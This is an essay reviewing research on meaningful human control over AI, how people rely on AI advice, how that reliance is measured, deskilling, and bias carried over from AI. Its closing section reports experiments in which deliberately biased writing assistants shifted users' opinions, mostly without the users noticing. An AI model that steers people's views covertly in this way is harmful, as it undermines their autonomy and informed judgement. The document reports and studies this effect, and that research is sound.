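If nobody notices that a system is failing, it may also be unclear who should answer for the result. This worry became prominent in debates about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. The aim was to avoid responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as situations where no moral agent is responsible.

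Diplomats and engineers took up the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based their answer on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug may fail this test because he would do the same thing however strong the reasons against it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat a machine as part of the way its users decide, so the people and the machine together must meet two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

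Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A system can give the right answer without tracking. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had it. It did well on similar pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore means asking what the system would do if the situation were different in some way that matters. The midnight count does badly on this test because, if half the people in a street were bedridden, the head of the office would have a strong reason to send buses there first, but the software would give no extra credit for reaching them.

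Tracing means that an outcome can be followed back to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system. *Human-controllable AI* explains that this person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may reasonably blame them for its effects. The choice that makes someone responsible may come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a pilot should check beforehand that a collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he had no fair chance to discover a fault, responsibility may lie with the designers or others who worked on the aircraft before him.

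The law sometimes holds people responsible without requiring this much control. Under strict liability, a court can make a company pay for damage even if the company took every reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that some forms of liability need only a simple causal connection, but they point out that criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that blaming people who lack these is unfair and difficult to enforce in court. A flooded resident could therefore receive compensation from the city even though nobody had meaningful control over the software. Sending the head of the office to prison would require a much better account of what she knew and could have done.

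This argument does not require the operator to have much discretion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track relevant *human* reasons, but these may be a programmer's or a legislator's instead of the operator's. A council that chose its objective carefully and understood the software could therefore meet both conditions while leaving the head of the office with little discretion. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. People who agree on the two conditions may still disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Veluwenkamp argues that existing accounts contain an ambiguity that needs resolving, and *Human-controllable AI* reports that "meaningful human control" still has no generally accepted definition.

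One way to make the idea more usable is to assign authority by level of risk. *Human-controllable AI* proposes that a system could decide alone in low-risk work such as data entry. In medium-risk work, such as moderating online content, it could propose decisions under human supervision. In high-risk work, such as robotic surgery, it would only support a human who decides. Xu (2025), who also co-wrote that chapter, proposes a more general rule in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, that humans should keep final authority over AI systems even when the two work together like colleagues. The two rules are compatible only if "final authority" includes the authority to let a machine decide.

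However, risk is an awkward guide to how much control people should have, because the most dangerous situations may leave the least time to act. A pacemaker, for example, is a high-risk device, but a person cannot approve each heartbeat. For such devices, Shneiderman recommends careful design, extensive testing and monitoring during use, so people exercise most of their control before an emergency.

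*Human-controllable AI* also suggests shifting authority between the human and the system during use. A power-grid system might run by itself while demand is stable, then hand control to a human dispatcher when a fault occurs. This saves the dispatcher's attention for the cases that need it, but it gives the hardest cases to someone who may have had little to do for hours. Shneiderman lists the difficulty of staying vigilant in such work as an unsolved problem. The same difficulty affects laws that call for human oversight.

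### Aims that people form along the way

A system can track people's reasons only if they have some, and Comes argues that people facing a complex problem may still be working out what they want. In her account of sensemaking, they do this by talking to one another, acting and seeing what happens. An objective set at the start therefore fixes the goal before they have decided what it should be.

She adds that people refuse some trade-offs outright because they find them morally wrong. The flood software's weight implies that enough extra speed would make up for leaving some bedridden residents behind. An official might reject that trade-off however much speed it gained, and Comes warns that putting such values into a formula can weaken their role as moral limits. A designer could address part of this concern by adding a constraint that rejects any plan that leaves those residents behind.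 But the constraint would not help the official decide what to do if the river rose so quickly that no plan satisfied it.

A defender of optimisation can reply that computers are fast enough for people to change the objective and run the calculation again. If the head of the office decides at nine in the evening that access matters as much as speed, she can set the weight to 0.5, and Plan B will rank first. Comes accepts much of this. She wants people to form and revise objectives together, translate the results into formal decision models where appropriate, and identify decisions that should stay with human judgement. She therefore disagrees with the defender of optimisation mostly about who may revise the objective and when.

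Revising the objective at the right time is difficult because someone must first notice that it needs revising. A screen that shows evacuation times draws attention to those times. Comes argues that first impressions from an AI system can become deeply ingrained and narrow the interpretations people later consider. Some revisions also require data that the software lacks. It can easily recalculate with a different weight, but it cannot identify people trapped by a broken lift if its data do not include lifts.

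If the head of the office can revise the weight, she can respond quickly, but she can also adjust it until the plan she already preferred comes first. That is a good reason for the council to fix the weight in a dry month, when nobody knows which street will flood. The council could still list events that would entitle her to change it, such as a transport failure at a care home, and require her to record why she did so. The software would then optimise a fixed objective for most of the night, but a person would have a recognised way to change it.

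How widely Comes's argument applies depends on how many decisions are of the kind she describes. She writes about "wicked" problems, in which people contest what the problem is and their values evolve as they deal with it. If we accept that description, a fixed objective is almost by definition not enough. But a wicked problem can contain ordinary ones, such as finding the quickest route for a bus. Comes supports her account with theory and earlier research on humanitarian response. She does not compare the results of teams that revised their objectives during a crisis with those of teams that kept them, so she gives a reason to allow revision but does not show how often it improves the outcome.

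### Whose agency counts

When a doctor can overrule a system, the patient bears most of the consequences. Suppose a hospital would catch 90 of every 100 cases of sepsis if its doctors always followed an alert, but catches 85 when they are free to ignore it, with the same number of false alarms. Five more patients then miss a timely diagnosis because the doctors have discretion. These figures are invented, but the same conflict between control and outcomes can arise wherever a rule does better than the people who may depart from it.

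Anyone who values the doctors' agency for its results should, in this case, want them to have less of it. Much of the case for human-centred design is also based on results. Shneiderman recommends high human control largely because he expects it to improve performance, and Buijsman and colleagues accept their programmer's loss of independence for the sake of better code. These arguments for control weaken if the expected benefits don't appear.

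Others value agency for itself, even when it makes the result somewhat worse. Shneiderman recognises this in activities such as playing the piano or baking. A pianist who insists on playing badly without help bears most of the consequences, and so does a patient who would rather manage her own pain relief than have a machine do it slightly better. The doctor's decisions, however, affect her patients. Her work may well be less satisfying without discretion, but it is hard to see why the five patients should be worse off for the sake of her satisfaction when nobody has asked them.

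Sometimes, though, the patient's agency depends on the doctor's. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether someone asking for opioids might be addicted to them. It examines the person's history of buying medicines, which can include painkillers for a pet. The patient can explain that the painkillers were for a pet, but this will help only if the doctor is willing to act on the explanation. A doctor who prescribes more than the system advises may get a reputation as an overprescriber, and could lose her licence or be prosecuted. She formally has the power to disagree with the system, but using it puts her at risk, so the patient loses the one person who might have acted on the explanation.

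To judge whether doctors' discretion serves its patients, a hospital needs to know not only that doctors have it, but also when they depart from the system's advice, what they know that the system does not, and how the patients fare afterwards. Even with good data on all of this, the patients themselves would still have to decide how much expected health they would give up to have a say in their own treatment.

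## How people use a system's advice, and how this is measured

To learn whether its doctors' discretion helps patients, a hospital has to find out what each doctor would have decided without the system. Ordinary records rarely show this. If a doctor orders antibiotics after a sepsis alert, the alert may have changed her mind, or she may have been about to order them anyway.

### From first judgement to final choice

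Researchers measure the effect of advice by splitting the decision into steps. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient and records her first judgement, that he does not have sepsis. The screen shows the system's advice, that he does, only after she has recorded this. She checks his blood pressure again, looks at his latest blood test, and either changes her judgement or keeps it. Her final choice affects the patient, but researchers also need her first judgement to know what the advice did.

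Psychologists have long used this sequence to study how people take advice from each other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adapted it to AI and defined two rates:

relative AI reliance = errors the person corrects by switching ÷ cases where only the system was right

relative self-reliance = right answers the person keeps ÷ cases where only the person was right

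Underreliance lowers relative AI reliance, and overreliance lowers relative self-reliance. Both rates exclude cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start. A doctor who already agrees with an alert, for example, will usually give the same answer whether she relies on it or ignores it.

The terms vary from study to study. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists three names for cases where a person starts out wrong, gets correct advice and ends up right: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

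### A hundred cases

Suppose the doctor judges 100 patients this way. Her first judgement is right for 70 of them, and the system's advice is right for 80.

| | Cases | The doctor's final choice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the system right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

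Her relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. She finishes with 79 right answers. The advice helped her, since she would have scored 70 alone, but the hospital would have scored 80 by following the system every time. The pair therefore did not achieve complementarity, which requires doing better together than either would alone. They would have scored 81 if she had kept her own right answer in two more cases, and 90 if she had chosen correctly in every disagreement.

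A simpler method is to count how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. By that count, the doctor follows right advice in 75 of 80 cases (94%) and rejects wrong advice in 4 of 20 (20%). But she already had the right answer in 60 of those 75 cases, and she had already made the same mistake in 10 of the 16 cases where she accepted wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference also matters ethically, because leading a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis is worse than failing to correct her mistake.

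We can also work out how much the doctor gained by telling good advice from bad. She switched in 21 of the 30 disagreements. If she had picked those 21 at random, she could have expected to correct 14 errors and keep 3 right answers, for a total of 77. Her judgement therefore gained her only two more correct cases. Switching at random cannot be expected to beat the system, because her expected total rises with each switch but reaches the system's 80 only if she switches every time.

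To do better than that, she needs some clue about when the system is wrong. If the alert often misfires for patients who have just had surgery, she can learn to doubt it on the surgical ward. If its errors have no pattern she can detect, Schemmer and colleagues say she should follow either her own judgement or the alert, whichever is right more often.

They reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for pairs that beat both the person and the system. Whether a pair meets this demanding standard depends on more than the person's behaviour. The doctor fails it here. But suppose the system were right in only 70 cases, with 10 where only it was right and 10 where only she was. With the same two rates, the pair would be right in 71.5 cases, and she would pass.

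Researchers learn more from separate rates for accepting correct advice and overriding wrong advice than from a single combined figure. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to a system's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the gain is not evidence that they got better at spotting errors. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people corrected more of their errors when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the advice. However, people who saw examples also gave up more of their right answers than people who saw no explanation.

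### Results across experiments

Most published experiments have turned out much like the doctor's hundred cases. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers and analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that reported how well people and the AI performed, both separately and together. To compare tasks that were scored differently, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

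In experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64. They did worse, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. These averages describe older systems than the ones people use now.

The overall averages also combine two very different results. When the AI was better than the person, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but when the person was better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

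Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. The hundred-case example supports this. If the doctor's and the system's figures are swapped, so that she is right in 80 cases and it is right in 70, but her two reliance rates stay the same, the pair scores 75.5, which is worse than she would do without the advice. Skill at the task alone therefore can't explain the bird result, and those participants must also have been better than our doctor at choosing between their own answers and the AI's.

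In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. The analysis left out tasks that neither could do alone. An evacuation may be one of these, since the head of the flood office cannot calculate routes for forty buses and the software cannot ring a care home. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (0.19), but there were too few results to rule out zero.

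Most participants also had little chance to find out when the system was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025). The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included a condition with such feedback.

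When participants got feedback, the person and system together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback they did worse (g = −0.17), though neither estimate clearly differed from zero. The difference was larger when the system also explained its advice. Together they then did clearly worse without feedback (g = −0.31) and better with it (g = 0.30), though the latter estimate is uncertain and based on only 24 effect sizes. A plausible reason is that someone who sees which words led a system to call a review fake cannot tell whether those words are good evidence until she learns which reviews were fake.

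None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to test whether feedback itself makes the difference. Even if it does, many decision-makers would benefit little, because they learn the outcomes of their decisions late or never. A doctor may learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a parole board waits years to learn how the prisoners it released behaved, and it never learns how those it kept in prison would have behaved.

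### Wrong advice and the option of not answering

In the ten cases where the doctor and the system were both wrong, she would have done best to say she didn't know and order another test. An experiment that makes people choose between two answers cannot record that response. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants who could always decline to answer.

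The researchers chose their six questions so that the AI would be wrong. All six concerned small visual details in films, such as the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. When they repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers from the same model, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect persisted when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it (35% and 1%).

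Across the conditions in which people were not paid for accuracy, they answered correctly 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have led some of them to give up answers they would have got right. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying people 10 cents for a right answer, taking away 10 cents for a wrong one and leaving their pay unchanged if they declined, so that answering pays on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the first experiment with payments, people with the AI got 17% right, declined 2% and lost an average of about 6 cents a question. People without it got 33% right, declined 21% and lost about 1 cent. The payments led people with access to advice to ask for it less often and give more right answers. When every question came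 with a reminder of the payment, people with the AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, while people without it declined 41% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. The participants, however, did not know it was wrong. Someone who has found that chatbots usually answer factual questions correctly may reasonably follow one on a film she barely remembers. Several newer models often answered the other five questions correctly, though all of them failed on Monica's vehicle. The experiments show well what happens when an unreliable source looks reliable, but not how often that happens. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

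Other experiments have varied whether the advice was right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator to assist her own reasoning (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*).

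The three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which invite a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers secretly controlled whether the AI assistant answered correctly.

CIOtrends' *Myslíme rychle, pomalu… a teď i uměle*, a Czech trade-press summary, gives the results of the first experiment. People without the assistant got 46% of the questions right. People who could use it got 71% right when the assistant's answers were correct and 31% when its answers were wrong. Those who consulted it accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

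The 80% acceptance rate for wrong answers overstates the harm. More than half the answers were wrong even without the assistant, so some people who accepted a wrong answer would have made a mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31% is a better measure of the harm. If people behaved the same way however often the assistant erred, these figures imply that access to it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. An acceptance rate also doesn't show how closely people examined the advice, because someone may check an argument carefully and still miss the flaw.

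In the third experiment, according to CIOtrends, participants rejected 42% of wrong advice, up from 20%, when they were paid for right answers and told after each question whether they had been right. This fits Berger and colleagues' view of feedback, though the payment may explain some of the increase. It also suggests that many participants could have caught more errors than they did, at least within a single session. It doesn't show whether people keep that ability after years of use.

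### Counting the same evidence twice

Sound advice can mislead people too, if they mistake it for new evidence. Suppose the head of the flood office thinks there is a 50% chance that the eastern road will flood. She reads the river gauge and raises her estimate to 75%. The system, using the same gauge, also reports a 75% chance. This gives her no new evidence, so she should stay at 75%. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate to 90%.

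The calculation is easiest in odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1, so the gauge reading multiplied the odds by 3. Counting it a second time multiplies them by 3 again, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%.

This mistake, known as correlation neglect, makes her too confident but doesn't by itself change her view that the road will probably flood. It can change her decision if she has other evidence. Suppose a lock-keeper upstream tells her that the water is being diverted, which should divide the odds of flooding by 4. The odds are then 3 to 4, a 43% chance, if she counts the gauge once, but 9 to 4, or 69%, if she counts it twice. Double counting therefore leads her to expect a flood despite the lock-keeper's report, which was the only information she was given that the system didn't have.

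Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, a group based mainly at MIT, built a mathematical theory of this problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). They divide the effect of advice into the value of what the system adds to what the person already knows and the loss from her combining the two badly. Advice makes decisions worse when the loss exceeds the value. This could not happen to a perfectly rational person, because she could always ignore the extra information.

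In a later paper, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when each outcome occurs. They use the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition:

combined evidence = w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A

Here ℓ_H is the person's own evidence in log-odds, ℓ_A is the system's, and the two *w*s are the weights she gives them. She answers yes if the weighted sum is above zero. Someone who neglects correlation entirely gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the system's a weight of β, which the researchers call trust. The right weights depend on the overlap, λ, the share of the system's evidence that the person already has. In the gauge example the overlap is complete, so giving both full weight counts the same evidence twice.

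Advice from a weak system can harm a person who ignores overlap whenever λ is greater than 1 − β/2. If she trusts the system fully (β = 1), this happens when she already has more than half of its evidence. With full trust and 90% overlap, she and the system together outperform either one alone only when the system's capability, a measure of how informative its evidence is, is between 0.8 and about 1.07 times her own. Below that range she would do better alone, and above it the system would do better without her. Halving her trust lowers the bottom of the range to 0.6 and the top to about 1.05. Some distrust can therefore protect a person who counts shared evidence twice, although it does not correct her mistake.

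Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. In the cases they analysed, accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI. People paired with GPT-4o, the stronger model, reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone reached 88%. People paired with Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model, did about as well as that model alone.

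The data did not show people double-counting as the theory describes. Participants gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis that participants ignored overlap completely. At that weight, the model predicts harm from double-counting only when overlap exceeds about 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so the experiment could hardly have revealed such harm. The theory identifies a real danger, but measuring how often it causes bad decisions would require settings with much more overlap, such as a doctor and a system reading the same test results.

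Kong and colleagues also estimated how much better-calibrated trust would improve results. They replaced participants' final choices with those of a simulated rule that followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, whereas the participants had followed it in 70%. This improved results by 2.6 percentage points, a gain that Infobae, a news site, reported as if participants had achieved it. The same kind of rule made results 1.4 points worse with Llama, apparently because people could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad, while the rule did not take the reasoning into account.

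The participants in ChatBench relied on AI too little, while those in the film experiments relied on it far too much. This difference has more to do with the advice than with human nature. GPT-4o was right 88% of the time, whereas the film advice was nearly always wrong. The ChatBench participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. A general claim that people trust AI too much or too little needs to specify at least how accurate the AI was and how people were given its advice.

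### What the different measures miss

Asking people how far they rely on a system would take much less work than recording two judgements for every case. Schemmer and colleagues asked their participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", but they treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an action. A client may distrust her bank's adviser and still decide that his suggestion is the best available. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone and reliance as acting on their advice.

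In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on a system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' trust would learn something about whether they might stop using the alert, but little about whether they followed it in the right cases.

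Workload scales measure how demanding a decision is for the person who makes it. On the best known, NASA's Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. These ratings matter in a flood, because an exhausted official may miss things that she would normally notice. But a low score can mean either that the software handled the bus timetables and left her more time to think about who needs the buses, or that she stopped thinking about the plan.

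Measures of the sense of agency assess whether people feel that they caused what happened. Some are questionnaires. Others are indirect, such as asking people to judge the time between a keypress and a tone. People tend to judge this interval as shorter when they press the key deliberately than when something else moves their finger. Psychologists disagree about whether this reflects intention or just a belief that one event caused the other. Either way, this measure concerns the link between an action and its immediate effect, not whether the person weighed the alternatives first.

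Reliance rates avoid these problems because they record what people do, but they leave out cases where the person and the system agree. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people less likely to scrutinise its reasoning. If agreement leads a doctor to stop checking the reasoning, her reliance rates won't show it. The rates also don't record why a doctor switches to the system's advice. She may have found a mistake in her own reasoning, or she may have wanted to avoid justifying a disagreement with the software.

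To calculate these rates, researchers also need to know the right answer. They can find out whether a hotel review was fake, but they can't learn from records of past floods whether speed should matter more than fair access. Even when they have an answer to check against, it may be based on a proxy. For example, a nurse might put a very sick patient into a special care programme against the advice of the hospital's algorithm, which has correctly predicted that his treatment will cost little. Researchers who judge her decision by the next year's costs will record it as a failure to follow right advice, while those who judge it by how ill he was will record that she kept a right answer despite wrong advice.

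## What repeated use does to skills and values

Most experiments on reliance last a single session and measure what people decide while they can see the advice. A doctor who uses a sepsis alert every day for years may become worse at recognising sepsis without it, or may adopt the priorities built into it. Such experiments cannot detect these changes.

### How to detect deskilling

Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a system does the task instead. To detect it, researchers measure how well people perform alone, give them the system for a while, take it away and measure again. They also need a comparison group that takes the same tests at the same times but never has the system.

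Suppose a hospital tests its doctors on recorded cases and they diagnose 70% correctly. It picks half of them at random and gives that half a sepsis alert for six months. When it tests that half again without the alert, they get 66% right. The alert may have lowered their score by four percentage points, but the new cases may have been harder, or the doctors may have been tired after a bad winter. If the doctors who never had the alert fell to 67%, the alert probably explains only one of the four points.

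A comparison group can also reveal harm that a before-and-after study would miss. If junior doctors with the alert stay at 70% while those without it improve to 75%, the alert has held back the first group's learning, even though nobody has got worse.

If people do worse after losing an AI system, that alone does not show that using it weakened their skills. A short-sighted person sees worse without her glasses, but the glasses have not damaged her eyes. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which students reviewed each other's work with help from an AI tool, then gave shorter and vaguer feedback when they no longer had it. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that this may not count as deskilling, because the study did not look at long-term effects.

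### A month of judging the news

An MIT experiment presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction followed most of this design but had no comparison group. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

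Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. (The abstract gives this as "15.3%", but the results section shows that the unit is percentage points.) Almost all of the fall came from fake items. People did not get more of the real items right, as they should have if they had simply become readier to call everything real.

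The judgements people made at the start of each session are weaker evidence of a lasting loss. They were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0 (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue after using the chatbot explains at least part of the larger fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions. They also acknowledge that they needed a group without AI. Such a group could have shown whether people were losing interest in the task or the later items were harder.

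The chatbot was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had removed in advance the six items, out of 55, that it misjudged. Participants had little reason to keep checking it, and those who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Over the month, 18 of the 67 participants went from scepticism to saying that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, but the group's unaided results did not improve.

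### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence from real work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps (growths on the bowel lining) while the doctor watches the video. A doctor's performance is often measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

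In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the main figures and describes the study as the only direct evidence of deskilling its search found. The 19 experienced doctors detected adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

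According to a media release on Scimex, a science news site, the centres decided at random which of the later examinations would use the software. That would stop doctors from saving the software for particular patients, but the season or the mix of patients could still have differed between the earlier and later periods and affected the results.

ICT&health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* gives an adenoma detection rate of 25.3% for examinations done with the software. This is 2.9 percentage points higher than the unaided rate in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than the doctors had achieved before the software arrived. Either something else had made adenomas harder to find, or the doctors had become less thorough even when the software was on.

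The journal later published letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). The Polish researchers replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question, and called for trials with careful control conditions. They also warned that deskilling could distort trials of the software. If doctors in a trial examine some patients with the software and others without it, and their unaided work gets worse, the software will look more useful than it is.

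A Norwegian trial then tested what happens after doctors stop using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
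| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their overall rate was also higher after the software was removed than before it was introduced, mostly because the mix of doctors doing the examinations had changed. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Even if each doctor's rate had stayed the same, this change would have raised the group's rate to about 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues found no clear sign that either group had gained or lost skill.

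They suggest that timing may explain why the two studies' results differ. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once doctors stop using the software.

But the Norwegian trial had no comparison group either. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations, on average, well over a year after their first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and others, which found no decline in unaided detection. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian trial's margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points, not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. The Polish result is therefore still concerning, but neither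 study can establish whether the software caused a loss.

### Errors that outlast the advice

People may also pick up a system's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave people a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI. When the help stopped, participants kept making the same errors as the AI.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their experiment with a group that never had the AI. They asked 243 people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue by judging whether each sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. The AI was wrong about every sample with 60% dark cells and right about the rest. Some participants read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

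| | First 60 images | Last 25 images, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI at first, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI at first, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The last row shows that the samples were easy, so the AI's advice very probably caused the errors. People who had used the AI also tended to follow its bias on unfamiliar samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

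The warning's benefit is less clear. In the second part, the people who had read it did not differ significantly from either those who never had AI or the unwarned group. An earlier experiment in the same paper found a clearer benefit. The whole task took about 13 minutes, so the results show only that the bias outlasted the advice by minutes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also found that people became more biased after repeated contact with a biased AI, in several kinds of task.

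These participants still wanted to apply the rule but were applying it badly, so they had lost competence while their values stayed the same. A change of opinion is harder to describe when there is no rule to check it against.

### Opinions that shift during writing

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

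Several of the same researchers later extended the experiment to other issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants again moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of its influence. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, and that warning participants about the bias, before or after writing, did not prevent the change.

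This could all be ordinary persuasion. Jakesch and colleagues use a definition of social influence that covers any shift in thoughts, feelings, attitudes or behaviour resulting from interaction with others, which would include a shift caused by a chat with a friend. People can come to believe something by arguing for it in writing, with or without a computer. These participants were also free to ignore the suggestions, and many may never have thought much about the issue before.

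But when a friend argues for something, we usually know what she is doing and can judge her reasons, whereas most people here did not know they were being persuaded. And if suggestions influence people more than reading the arguments does, the strength of the arguments cannot fully explain the effect. This matters for authenticity if, as Buijsman and colleagues propose, people must at least be able to become aware that their values have changed.

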